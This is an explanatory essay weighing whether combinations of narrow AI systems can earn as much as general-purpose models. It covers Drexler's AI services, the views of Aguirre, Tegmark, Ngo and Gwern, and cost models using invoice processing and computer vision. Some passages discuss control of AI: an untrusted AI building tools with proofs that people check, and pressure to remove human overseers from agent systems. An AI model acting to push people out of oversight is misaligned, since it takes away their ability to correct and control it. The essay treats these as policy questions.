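# Can combinations of narrow AI systems match the economic returns of general-purpose AI?

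## What is being compared, and what counts as a return

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ greatly in breadth. Some do a single thing, such as reading number plates. Others, like the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can draft a contract, repair a spreadsheet and explain a blood test without retraining. Some researchers fear that humans will lose control of broad systems as these become more capable and independent. They propose to get the benefits of AI from specialised systems instead, combined when a job needs more than one. A society gives up little economically by choosing combinations of specialised systems if they earn about as much as broad systems, but if they earn much less, firms will resist the choice and governments will find it hard to maintain.

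### Four kinds of system

A narrow model can do only one task or a small family of tasks. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A factory inspection model is more typical. Engineers train it on photographs of sound and cracked castings, and it then sorts castings. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares narrow AI to ordinary software, because its individual results may surprise people but its scope does not. For example, a chess program can find a move nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess.

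A general-purpose model is a single model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many unrelated tasks without retraining it. It becomes an agent when it takes actions itself, such as sending messages, changing records or running programs, instead of only supplying text for a person to act on, as a simpler assistant does. To take actions, it needs a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, checks and code that engineers build around a model so it can do a job.

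The derived specialist falls between these two. Developers make it by giving a general-purpose model further training for one field or task, and it may keep much of the original model's breadth. Aguirre expects that developers with a fixed computing budget would spend perhaps half of it on general training and the rest on a narrower range of tasks. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, he writes that the result would be "super-human narrow capability backstopped by near-human general intelligence".

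The remaining kind is the composition, in which several models and ordinary programs together do work that none of them does alone. Some part of it has to assign the work. In simple compositions this is a router, a program or small model that picks which model receives each request. In more elaborate ones, an orchestrator model splits the job into steps, assigns them and combines the results. A composition is strictly narrow only if no part of it, including the router or orchestrator, is a general-purpose model.

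The everyday job of processing a supplier's invoice shows the differences better than the definitions do. When a manufacturer receives an invoice, someone must read it, compare it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived, charge it to the right account, query anything odd and release the payment. Suppose this invoice bills for 90 pumps when the order was for 100, and adds a freight charge that a buyer accepted by email last week.

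A narrow model trained on labelled scans of invoices extracts the supplier's name, the date, the order number and the total. A clerk handles everything else, including the puzzle about the pumps.

The derived specialist is a language model that the firm has trained further on ten years of its own invoices and the account codes its clerks chose. It extracts the same details and proposes a code. Because it has kept its general command of language, it can also point out the shortfall and draft a letter to the supplier, but somebody has to fetch the purchase order for it and send the letter.

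The composition uses one small model to read the scan, another to choose the account and a third to score the risk of fraud, while an ordinary program compares quantities and prices. A router passes clean invoices straight to payment and sends the rest to a clerk. This invoice fails two checks, so it goes to the clerk. The firm could replace the router with a language model that works out what to do about short deliveries. Fewer invoices would then reach the clerk, but the composition would no longer be strictly narrow.

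The general-purpose agent has a page of instructions and access to the mailbox and the accounts system. It confirms that 90 pumps arrived, finds the buyer's approval of the freight charge in the mail, posts the invoice and asks the supplier about the other ten. It could also pay a forged invoice, so a prudent firm will limit the payments it can release and have a person check a sample.

The line between an agent and a composition is blurry in practice. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, writes in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the most capable systems at the time were already hybrids that joined language models to long-term memory, databases and code compilers. He expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a hybrid too. Joining parts therefore does not by itself keep a system narrow or safe. Whether a system contains a general-purpose model matters more for sorting the evidence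 than whether it is built from parts.

### General-purpose models inside narrow products

Products that look narrow to the customer very often run on a general-purpose model. A software company may sell a product that only handles invoices, and the product may work by sending each scan to a large language model with a fixed set of instructions. Coding assistants and research tools are built similarly, and Aguirre lists both among his examples of the controllable AI he would like to see more of. He describes modern composite systems as having one model that provides "the core cognitive capacity" and possibly several others that do narrower tasks around it.

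If the invoice product makes a great deal of money, that is good evidence that a general-purpose model earns well inside a narrow wrapper. It doesn't show that a strictly narrow composition would have earned the same, since nobody has tried taking the general-purpose model out. The product's accounts can also be misleading, because the software company pays only a small fee each time it uses the language model. The fee can be small because the model's developer spreads the cost of training over customers in many other industries. In an economy without general-purpose models, the company could not buy this service.

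Sometimes the general-purpose model is used only to train the narrow tool. Aguirre notes that the high cost of running large models already pushes companies towards smaller, more specialised ones "distilled" from them, meaning trained on the large models' outputs. A distilled invoice reader may be able to read only invoices. A composition of such readers can count as strictly narrow when it runs, but its low cost depends on the large model used to train them.

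Tegmark's own plan relies on an AI that is not narrow to make narrow tools. As Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports from a talk he gave in Lisbon, people would write the specification for a tool, and a powerful but untrusted AI would then create the tool, write its code and prove that it meets the specification. People would need to check only the proof, which is far easier than finding one. The finished tool could be as narrow as anyone likes, but a fair account of what it earns has to include a share of the cost of the AI that made it.

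### What Aguirre and Tegmark claim

Aguirre is the chief executive and Tegmark the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Their statements are best read as two versions of one position.

Aguirre's version rests on three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He locates the danger in systems that are high in all three, a combination he describes as so far unique to humans. Systems with one of the properties worry him least. His examples are an auction-bidding bot (autonomous only), a small language model (general only) and the Go program AlphaGo (highly capable, but narrow and easy to control). He considers systems with two more useful and riskier, and says they call for "major efforts to manage". He would not allow systems with all three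 until someone can guarantee their safety.

He calls everything short of that Tool AI, a category much wider than narrow AI. *Keep the Future Human* defines it as "human-competitive general-purpose AI, narrow AI, and guaranteed control". The permitted systems include capable general "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and general systems at human but not superhuman level. They also include combinations in which no single part comes near AGI and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, an idea he credits to Eric Drexler and others. So a firm could process its invoices with a general-purpose model and stay within his rules. But he thinks such tools are probably manageable only as long as they remain comparable to the most advanced systems of March 2025, when he was writing. The leading models are well beyond that level, so his allowance now covers less of the market.

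He claims in the chapter that Tool AI "can yield (almost) everything humanity wants", and that by holding back from superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He bases this partly on narrow systems that already outperform people at recognising speech, playing games and modelling scientific data. By his figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. He also argues that medicine and physics already have plenty of human experts, whose work good tools would speed up. He grants that cures for disease would come later this way, and calls the delay "a real cost". If AGI has some large benefit that tools cannot supply, he thinks humanity should wait for it until the technology is safe.

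To support his case for narrow AI, he quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 and Claude were already "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Webb was making an informed guess about what would happen if general-purpose models stopped getting larger but could still be refined without limit. His guess has no bearing on an economy that never had general-purpose models.

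By tool AI, Tegmark means AI that people can keep under control and use for particular purposes, which doesn't limit how broad it can be. He writes in *The Hopium Wars* that tool AI can accomplish almost everything "we are currently excited about using AI for", and his examples include the Nobel-winning work on proteins, self-driving cars, customised education, energy technology and cheaper goods and services. He predicts that countries which follow this course will become vastly wealthier than they are today, but an economy with AGI might be wealthier still. When he compares the two directly, he claims only that AGI would for now add little to what tool AI can provide, not enough to justify the risk of losing control for good. In Lisbon he said more bluntly that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

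Tegmark and Aguirre also define AGI differently. Tegmark means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. Aguirre's "full" AGI works at or above the level of top human experts. He puts general systems at the level of an average person in a separate, lower category, which he would permit. Doing without AGI therefore means giving up more under Tegmark's definition than under Aguirre's.

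Neither argument depends on the economic returns being equal. Both men think the danger is grave enough to justify a sizeable loss of income, though neither the chapter nor *The Hopium Wars* gives a figure for that loss. Others have stated the economic claim with fewer reservations. In an endorsement on the essay's website, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "we can get those enormous benefits without creating artificial general intelligence".

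The position has not softened since. In March 2026 a coalition issued the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement of principles which promises that trustworthy and controllable AI tools will help to create "unprecedented health and prosperity". *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes the coalition as ranging from faith groups and conservative media voices to labour unions. Aguirre has also written a series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*, which he discussed on a Future of Life Institute podcast released in May 2026. The episode's notes describe his alternative to the race to replace people as "purpose-built AI tools", which humans would control and answer for. "Purpose-built" puts more emphasis on specialised systems than his 2025 definition did, so his case depends more on how well such systems perform.

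### Returns to whom

An economic return is the value of the work a system produces minus all its costs. The figure depends on whose value and costs it includes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invoice system saves the manufacturer $100,000 a year in labour and late fees. The manufacturer spends $30,000 a year on integration, which covers joining, testing, supervising and maintaining the parts and fitting them to the workplace. It also pays the developer $40,000, so the return to the user is $30,000. If the developer spends $25,000 on building and running the system, its return is $15,000, and the combined return is $45,000. If a rival then forces the price down to $28,000, the user's return rises to $42,000 and the developer's falls to $3,000. The total is still $45,000, because the price only moves money between them. A developer's revenue is therefore a poor guide to what its system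 is worth, and a system that is a bargain for users may be one that no developer wants to build.

Companies favour breadth partly because, as Aguirre explains, the maker of a general-purpose model can try to sell to every sector at once instead of choosing one. He describes the potential return as a significant share of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion, which developers would capture by replacing paid labour. Specialised systems could serve the economy just as well without offering their makers returns on that scale. Still, he expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry, with money going into better and more specialised small models and probably more room for start-ups.

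The return to the economy also includes effects on people who neither made nor bought the system. The manufacturer counts the clerk's wages as a saving, but the economy gains only if the clerk goes on to do something else of value. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which automation raises productivity and wages together up to a point, after which productivity keeps rising and wages collapse. He concludes that stopping short of AGI would secure the productivity gains and protect wages. But it would secure only some of those gains, because output in the same modelling keeps growing after wages fall. His argument is therefore about who gets the income, and the modelling counts somewhat against the idea that total income would be the same with or without AGI.

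### Three versions of the question

Whether compositions can match general-purpose models is really several questions, and they get harder as the conditions come closer to real work.

The easiest standard for narrow systems to meet is equal results on a fixed list of tasks, and the way it is defined almost guarantees them a strong case. Aguirre argues that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers can probably devise a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. With enough money, they could do this for each task on the list.

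Even so, two systems with similar scores on single steps can perform very differently on a whole job. Aguirre points out that a task of twenty steps, each done correctly 97% of the time, comes out right only about half the time. If each step is done correctly 99% of the time, the success rate rises to about 82%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody catches them along the way.

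A stricter version requires equal results at equal total cost, counting engineers' time as well as computing. This matched-budget comparison is the version that matters most to a firm choosing what to buy. Aguirre concedes in a note to *Engineering the future* that modular systems "might require more engineering effort" than single large networks trained with massive computation, and he looks to legal limits on computation to make the modular path the more practical one. Such limits could well make compositions the better buy, but they would do so by making the alternative more expensive or unavailable, without increasing what a composition produces.

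The hardest version covers all work, including tasks that nobody listed in advance. The manufacturer may next face a new customs levy, or a supplier that sends credit notes in Portuguese. With a strictly narrow composition, someone has to notice the new task, collect examples, train a part and connect it, and a clerk does the work until then. A general-purpose model will often make a passable attempt the same day. Some tasks that look narrow also involve many such surprises. Aguirre gives the example of driving, which fairly small AI systems can do fairly reliably, but doing it reliably enough to be safe requires extensive knowledge of the real world.

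Tegmark's claim about what people are "currently excited about" is close to the fixed-list version, with a list that dates from 2024. Aguirre's "(almost) everything humanity wants" extends to all work, though he admits there would be a delay. Neither claims equal results at equal cost in an open market. Performance on a list of tasks is easy to test, so most direct comparisons can be made there. The amount and value of the economy's work outside any list are much harder to measure, and could easily matter more than a tie on the listed tasks.

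## Arguments for and against dividing work among AI services

A fixed collection of narrow systems does badly on tasks that nobody listed in advance. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) gave the fullest answer to this problem in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposing that one of the services should be to build new services. Aguirre credits him with the idea that a whole can be general even though none of its parts is.

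### A service that builds services

Drexler describes AI as a set of services that each perform a bounded task, including some that only coordinate other services. He reasons that buyers value an AI system for what it can do, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. AI safety researchers at the time often pictured progress as ending instead in a single AGI agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites its own software.

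He then argues that if AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, it can do the same with the tasks of AI developers, because those are human tasks too. He divides a developer's work into interpreting a client's request, suggesting an implementation, asking for clarification, building and testing the system, monitoring it in use, and upgrading it. Each of these tasks can become a service, and once these services work together, a customer with a new task can order a new service. He calls the result comprehensive AI services and regards it as a form of general intelligence in its own right.

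Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles. Similar tasks lie close together, a broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a task that nobody has automated. When a request arrives, software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the service whose numbers are closest. This search takes little computation. Drexler cites an algorithm, used by Alibaba to recommend products, that finds the 100 nearest entries among more than ten million in milliseconds. If the request falls into a gap, an automatic process tries to train a service for it. If that fails, broader and more resource-intensive research systems take over.

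In the invoice office, the existing services would not be able to handle a new customs levy. The development services would ask the accounts manager how to treat the levy and then build the missing part, so the firm's own staff would not have to build it. The first invoice with the levy would be slow and expensive to process, but later ones would not be, because the part would already exist.

He concludes from this that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". No single service needs every skill, and a technology that could build a self-improving agent could more easily build services. Customers could also test parts separately, compare rival providers and use one system to check another. He still thinks someone will probably build AGI unless others prevent it, because so many people want to.

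This conclusion is mostly about autonomy. Drexler argues against the need for an agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals, but he has no objection to services with broad knowledge. One of his main examples is a translation service that draws on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering but only translates. The development services need even more breadth, since they have to understand whatever a client might ask for. He expects them to delegate to narrower services, but in 2019 he could point only to early pieces of such a system, such as programs that search for better network designs within limits set by people. If the developer turns out to be a general-purpose model, the combination of services can be strictly narrow only while it handles familiar work.

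He argues separately against very broad single systems. He doubted that anyone could efficiently train one system for conversation, driving and AI research, because researchers then struggled to transfer learning even between similar video games. "Generality is a challenge, not a default", he wrote. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2018, but language models have since made much of it outdated. In 2023 he acknowledged that they had shown how one general technology can provide many distinct services, though he still saw no persuasive case for powerful unified agents.

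Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that Drexler's model needs updating because training a separate model from scratch for each task is wasteful when developers can adapt one broad model to many tasks. A commenter on the post went further, objecting that the field could have developed modular services but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, and that general workers do not rule out divided work, since human labour is divided even though human assistants can be highly general.

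### What firms and their specialists show

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) uses the history of firms to support the services model. Most scholars today do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. Marx and Engels had expected a main monopolist to dominate each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything, and many people found this plausible. Firms constantly choose whether to make something or buy it. A firm does better to make what it must coordinate tightly with its core decisions and what it cannot easily specify in a contract with an outsider. Without such reasons to be big, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

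Hanson calls a service "lumpy" if it covers a wide set of tasks because splitting them up would be very wasteful. He thinks critics of AI services expect large lumps without good reason. In his view, they overlook the failed forecasts that giant firms would emerge, and how often beginners overestimate the ease of building large software systems without internal structure.

His distinction between making and buying is useful for sorting jobs. A manufacturer can easily write a contract for reading invoices, with a list of fields and a permitted error rate, but would struggle to write one for dealing sensibly with anything odd a supplier sends. However, the history of firms is about who owns and manages an activity, not how many models do the work. One developer can sell the same general-purpose model to ten thousand small firms, and one company can own thousands of narrow systems. A participant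 in the discussion of Barnett's post recalls Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

A bigger problem with the comparison to human firms is that their specialists are general-purpose workers in narrow roles. A tax accountant can also read ordinary letters, notice that a colleague has misunderstood something and learn a new form in an afternoon. The success of firms is therefore good evidence for dividing work, but only weak evidence for dividing it among AI systems that can do nothing outside their assigned task.

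How far to divide work is an old question in economics. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that people divide it until the costs of coordination outweigh the gains. Suppose a product requires many tasks, and a team of n people shares them out equally. As n grows, each person has fewer tasks and can spend more time learning each one. In a simple version of the model, output per person is A·n^θ, where A is basic productivity and θ measures how strongly extra learning time raises skill. Coordination costs per person, from misunderstandings, delays and conflicts of interest, are λ·n^β. If β is larger than θ, output minus coordination costs is highest at

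n* = (θA / λβ)^(1/(β − θ)).

With the invented values A = 10, θ = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 1, the best team has 25 specialists.

In this model, people gain from specialising because learning uses up their limited time. Drexler himself stresses that AI is different. Learning elementary mathematics absorbs millions of person-years every year because each child starts afresh, whereas developers can copy a trained model's skills with a download. They can also run a thousand copies on different jobs at once. In terms of learning time, at least, a model that knows tax law loses nothing by also knowing chemistry. If θ falls to 0.1 in the example, the best team shrinks from 25 specialists to a single generalist.

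But coordination may become easier too. Software parts can exchange results instantly, and they do not compete for promotion. If λ also falls to 0.1, the best number rises again to about 13. The theory therefore does not settle in general whether AI work should be divided, because copying weakens one reason humans specialise, while easier communication makes specialising more practical. People have to measure which effect is larger.

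Drexler thinks the case for specialised learning in humans largely applies to AI. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so developers can train systems for them in parallel. This saves time, but the pressure to specialise is weaker for AI than for humans, because a developer has to teach a model each skill only once, while a society has to teach it to every new worker.

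Other reasons for dividing work among AI services are stronger. A small model may be cheaper to run on an easy task, and training on one task can damage performance on another. Firms also want independent checks, which are hard to get from two copies of one model because the copies are likely to share blind spots. But some reasons for dividing work among people require only separate roles, which copies of one model can fill. For example, a careful firm does not let the person who approves new suppliers also release payments, and it could keep those powers separate by giving two copies of a general-purpose model different permissions.

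### Jobs that are hard to split

In a passage that Hanson quotes, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah draws the opposite lesson from the history of machine learning. Shah thinks that when developers can train a system end to end, it will work better than a structured one. In end-to-end training, a single network learns every step from raw input to final result, and developers adjust the whole network according to how good the result is. A structured system divides the work into stages that people choose. Shah saw end-to-end training outperform structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and thought the same was happening in robotics.

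This could happen in the invoice office. In the composition, the model that reads the scan passes on the supplier, the order number and the total. It has no field for a note such as "10 to follow" scribbled in the margin, so the later stages never receive it. A network trained end to end could learn to use such notes, but it would need many invoices with known correct outcomes, and an auditor would find its decisions harder to trace.

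This is good evidence against dividing a single task by hand. It is weaker evidence for merging different tasks, because a network that translates better when trained as a whole would not necessarily translate better if it also learned to drive. Drexler makes a similar point when he asks what it would mean to train a system end to end for every purpose at once. Developers of language models later found a partial answer by training models to predict text of every kind and then adapting them to particular jobs. Shah also accepted that structured systems tend to arrive sooner and need less computation, but he predicted that a unified AGI would beat services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

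Drexler counters with a 2017 experiment by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, in which a translation system learned to divide labour on its own. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands, and the experts specialised in particular features of meaning and grammar. The design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. The experiment shows that specialisation helps inside a large system, but the experts learned their roles as parts of one network and were not services that a customer could buy separately. It is therefore about as good an argument for large unified models as for compositions.

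In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) thinks that a modular system will compete badly with one that learns its own internal structure if people have to specify, or even just understand, each module's role. He does not object to modules themselves. His example is writing the comments. He had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time, and that impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

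Work is easy to divide among AI services when each step produces a short result that somebody can check, such as the order number on an invoice. It is harder to divide when each step depends on nearly everything learned in the others, as in writing an essay. People divide large intellectual projects by talking at length and building a common understanding, which again relies on general-purpose workers. Ngo and Drexler therefore disagree partly about how much valuable work is of each kind, which neither of them estimates.

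Ngo adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need the same faculties, merging them into one system is probably more efficient, especially if that system can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. The success of language models gives this argument considerable support. Reading a contract, answering a complaint and explaining a blood test all require a command of language and a lot of common knowledge, so it would make little sense to build these separately for each task.

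Developers could instead put the common faculties into one shared component. Drexler favours this kind of reuse. For example, a driving system that has learned only from roads may know little about children chasing balls, but it could draw on a component that has learned about people in many settings. This design is workable, but a shared component that understands language and people in general is close to a general-purpose model. The objection is therefore strong against strictly narrow compositions but much weaker against derived specialists, which start with the shared faculties built in.

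The component that assigns work to the services raises a similar problem. According to Ngo, combining modules to do well at new tasks is difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world. He guesses that Drexler would build this component from bounded services too, which would again raise the question of how well such a division competes. A simple router is enough for familiar work, such as routine invoices, but a narrow router cannot work out what a job involves when no one has planned the combination of services. A system made only of narrow services can therefore cover a great many tasks, but it will have trouble combining them in ways its builders did not foresee.

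Ngo was still broadly sympathetic to one economic claim. He expected AI services to be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, and his doubts were about what would happen after that.

### Advice, action and bottlenecks

The objections so far concern breadth, but *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen (2016), concerns autonomy. His "tool AIs" only supply information for people to act on, so the term covers less than it does for Aguirre and Tegmark. He argues that agents will outcompete these tools because acting is worth money and also makes a system more intelligent.

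The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole job speeds up when part of it does:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved steps took, and s is how many times faster they have become. Suppose a clerk takes ten hours to process a batch of invoices, and a composition takes over steps that used to fill eight of those hours. If it does those steps ten times faster, the batch takes 2.8 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6. If it does them instantly, the clerk's other two hours of work remain, so the speed-up is five, and improving the existing parts cannot raise it further. A system that also did one of those two hours of work instantly would raise the speed-up to ten.

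The kind of system that would help depends on how the clerk spends those two hours. The clerk may be handling unusual cases that none of the narrow models can, which would mean the combination lacks breadth. Or the clerk may be approving payments that the software has already prepared correctly. In that case the system lacks only autonomy, and the firm could remove the bottleneck by letting the existing narrow system make the payments.

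Gwern's examples are mostly of the latter kind. He points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, the system can never become more than twice as fast while the overseer stays. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the human partners at first helped considerably by choosing among suggested moves. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human partners' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. The example shows that removing people can improve results, but chess programs are among the narrowest kinds of software, so it doesn't show whether the replacement has to be general.

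Amdahl's law is also an incomplete guide to economic returns, because it describes how long one job takes when its steps are done in sequence. A firm that cares more about cost than delay can have several clerks work in parallel and save up to 80% of its labour cost, which may be enough. The law's limit on speedup also applies to general-purpose agents if someone has to check their work.

The human share can shrink over time, too. Drexler notes that when many copies of a system pool their experience, people have to advise on a new situation only once, and every copy benefits. He also thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, so he sees little disadvantage in leaving these to people. Peter McCluskey, another commentator Hanson quotes, guessed that having people check each subtask in curing cancer might delay cures by hours to months compared with an autonomous agent. A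 delay of hours would hardly matter in drug development, but one of months would lead to more deaths, and in high-frequency trading even a second would be far too long.

Ngo expects pressure to work faster and cut costs to push people out of such systems one by one. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. This is again an argument about autonomy. It supports breadth only if replacing the executive requires a single system that understands the whole business, which seems likely but is a separate claim.

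Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think about each problem. In some experiments, shifting effort towards the quantities that prove hard to estimate can gain 50% or more over dividing it evenly. He offers a short proof that agents are never worse than advisers, provided they have enough data to learn when not to act. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever an adviser does.

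The proof covers capability but not cost, and a firm also has to count the damage from wrong actions and the expense of supervision. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. Many of the actions on his list also take place inside a model's own computation. One is attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on the relevant parts of its input. A language model that only drafts letters uses attention constantly, without any access to the payment system. But an adviser that needs new data from the world has to wait for people to run each experiment, which is a serious handicap for experiments that take seconds and a small one for those that take a month.

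The computer scientist Boaz Barak replies to this argument that most of a system's intelligence need not come from taking actions. Developers train a language model in an enormous number of small steps, and it would be impractical to have the model act and wait for a result at each one. Predicting existing text takes far fewer resources. He estimated that if someone built a share-trading agent on GPT-4, 99.9% of the computation would have gone into the underlying predictor, which he calls an "intelligence forklift", with only a thin layer added to make it an agent. His figure is out of date because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. His broader point still partly holds, because today's agents start from models trained to predict text.

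However, Barak's forklift is a general-purpose model, so his argument gives a reason to think that broad advisers can do most of the intellectual work, but not that narrow ones can. He also expects people to build agents, accepts that they will be useful for driving, writing code and trading, and says he does not claim that an economy restricted to tools could get the same economic benefits.

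## Fixed and running costs of many narrow models against one general model

Matthew Barnett used a hypothetical example to support his case against training a separate model for every task. In the example, automating any one task from scratch, such as translation, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, developers can build a general-purpose model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for another $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but after 100 tasks the separate models have cost $100 trillion, while the general model and its adaptations have cost about $1.1 trillion.

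The principle is economies of scope, where producing several things together costs less than producing each alone because they share something expensive, as passenger and freight trains share a track. Economies of scale, by contrast, come from producing more of the same thing.

Barnett probably overstates the saving, because he assumes a narrow model costs as much as the general one. Let F be the cost of the general model, c the cost of adapting it to a task, and S the cost of a separate narrow model. The general model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds F / (S − c), which in his example is one. Real narrow models, such as AlphaFold, can need far less computation than a general one. If a general model costs $10 billion, a narrow one $5 million and an adaptation $50,000, the general model is cheaper only above about 2,020 tasks. An economy has many more tasks than that. A single firm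 usually has fewer, but it pays only a fee for each use of the general model.

The example also supports adapting narrow models from a shared starting model, which is not quite the same as using a general model every day. Barnett expected developers to compress each adapted model as far as its task allowed, because broad models cost more to run. He thought translation needs far less computation than a chief executive's job. A firm therefore has to work out whether it would save more on development by sharing a model or on running costs by specialising.

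### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a firm can either send each request to a general-purpose model or build a specialist that is cheaper to run. Over V uses, the general model costs V times its cost per use. The specialist costs V times a smaller amount, plus the cost of building and integrating it. The two totals are equal at the break-even volume:

V* = (building cost + integration cost) / (general cost per use − specialist cost per use).

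Integration cost here means only what the specialist needs beyond what the general model would have needed anyway.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an invoice reader costs $200,000 to build and integrate, and then 0.5 cents per invoice to run, compared with 5 cents for the general model. It saves 4.5 cents per invoice, so it breaks even after about 4.4 million invoices. A retailer that receives four million invoices a year would recover the cost in just over a year. A manufacturer that receives 20,000 a year would need 222 years, or longer if it counted upkeep.

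A combination of narrow models needs a higher volume to break even. If the firm needs three such models, to read the invoice, choose the account and score the risk of fraud, it spends $600,000 and pays 1.5 cents per invoice. If the general model does all three jobs for the same 5 cents per invoice, the firm breaks even at about 17 million invoices.

Mistakes can matter more than any of this. If a mistake costs L to put right, the bottom of the fraction becomes

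(general cost per use − specialist cost per use) + L × (general error rate − specialist error rate).

Suppose the specialist misreads 3% of invoices and the general model 2%, and each misreading costs $2 in clerk time. The specialist's saving per invoice then falls from 4.5 cents to 2.5, and the break-even volume rises to 8 million invoices. If a misreading costs more than $4.50, the specialist never pays for itself. If the specialist is more accurate than the general model, avoiding errors adds to its saving, and it can be worth building even if it is no cheaper to run.

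Much of the cost of building a narrow model is often labelling, which means paying people to mark the right answers in the training examples. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares Laya, a small decision model that runs on an ordinary processor in about 12 milliseconds per item, with Jev, a service that charges for each decision. Under the paper's test, labels must cost less than the fees they replace. For example, 5,000 labels at 50 cents each must save at least $2,500 in fees, which is 2.5 million decisions at a tenth of a cent each. Over part of the range the paper charts, training Laya further is not worthwhile at any label price.

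Within a firm, some tasks come up more often than others. A narrow model for routine invoices may break even in months, while one for customs disputes never does. The cheapest system will then often use narrow models for the common tasks and a general model for the rest. A firm that wants to use only narrow models must either build some that lose money or leave the rare tasks to its staff.

### Custom vision systems before and after general models

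The most detailed attempt to calculate these costs for a whole economy is now mostly of historical interest. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which visual tasks American businesses could profitably automate with computer vision. They searched nearly 20,000 task descriptions in a US Department of Labor database and found 414 that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They then surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a replacement would have to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared it with five years' pay for the task.

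Engineering costs an estimated $1,765,000 to build each system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, at a 5% discount rate, the total is about $2.9 million, excluding data and computing. The build and maintenance figures come from a single case study of a time-series prediction project, so they are rough even for 2024.

Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients by eye takes up about 6% of the job, so a camera that spotted spoiled food could save around $14,000 a year. Five years of savings would be worth about $65,000 today, a small fraction of the $2.9 million engineering cost. A bakery would need some 220 bakers to cover that cost alone.

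Svanberg and colleagues found that firms acting separately would gain by automating only 23% of vision work across the economy, measured by wages. When they lowered their cost assumptions one at a time, no single change raised the share above 33%, even an 80% cut in engineering costs. The work is spread in small amounts over many firms, so costs have to fall by a large factor before it is worth automating modestly more of it.

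Sharing the systems made much more difference. If one system did each task for the entire US economy, 88% of vision work would be worth automating, and sharing within industry groups would achieve most of that gain. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers describe the obstacle as "last mile" customisation, which means adapting a general technology to each user at high cost. They expect firms that sell one system to a whole industry to spread much of this cost across their customers.

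*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same MIT group, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Partial automation is often the cheapest choice because the last few points of accuracy are expensive. In the model, a modest system can save 80% of the labour in a task with two possible answers, and one with four times the data and twenty times the size saves 91%. With 500 possible answers, the same two systems save 35% and 75%. Firms acting alone would automate 10.8% of vision work, measured by pay, and only 2.4% completely. If each industry group shared its systems, the total would be 96.7%. The drop from 23% to 10.8% reflects the two papers' different estimates of the cost of accuracy, not a trend. Both papers find that sharing matters more than anything else they vary.

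One developer could sell a crack detector to every foundry in the country and recover its costs through economies of scale alone, without any general-purpose model. But the shared-cost figures are upper limits, because they count the cost of building each system only once and leave out the cost of winning and connecting thousands of customers. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that any outside supplier would capture more than a fraction of its market. They also note that a system trained to find broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding cancer in ultrasound images.

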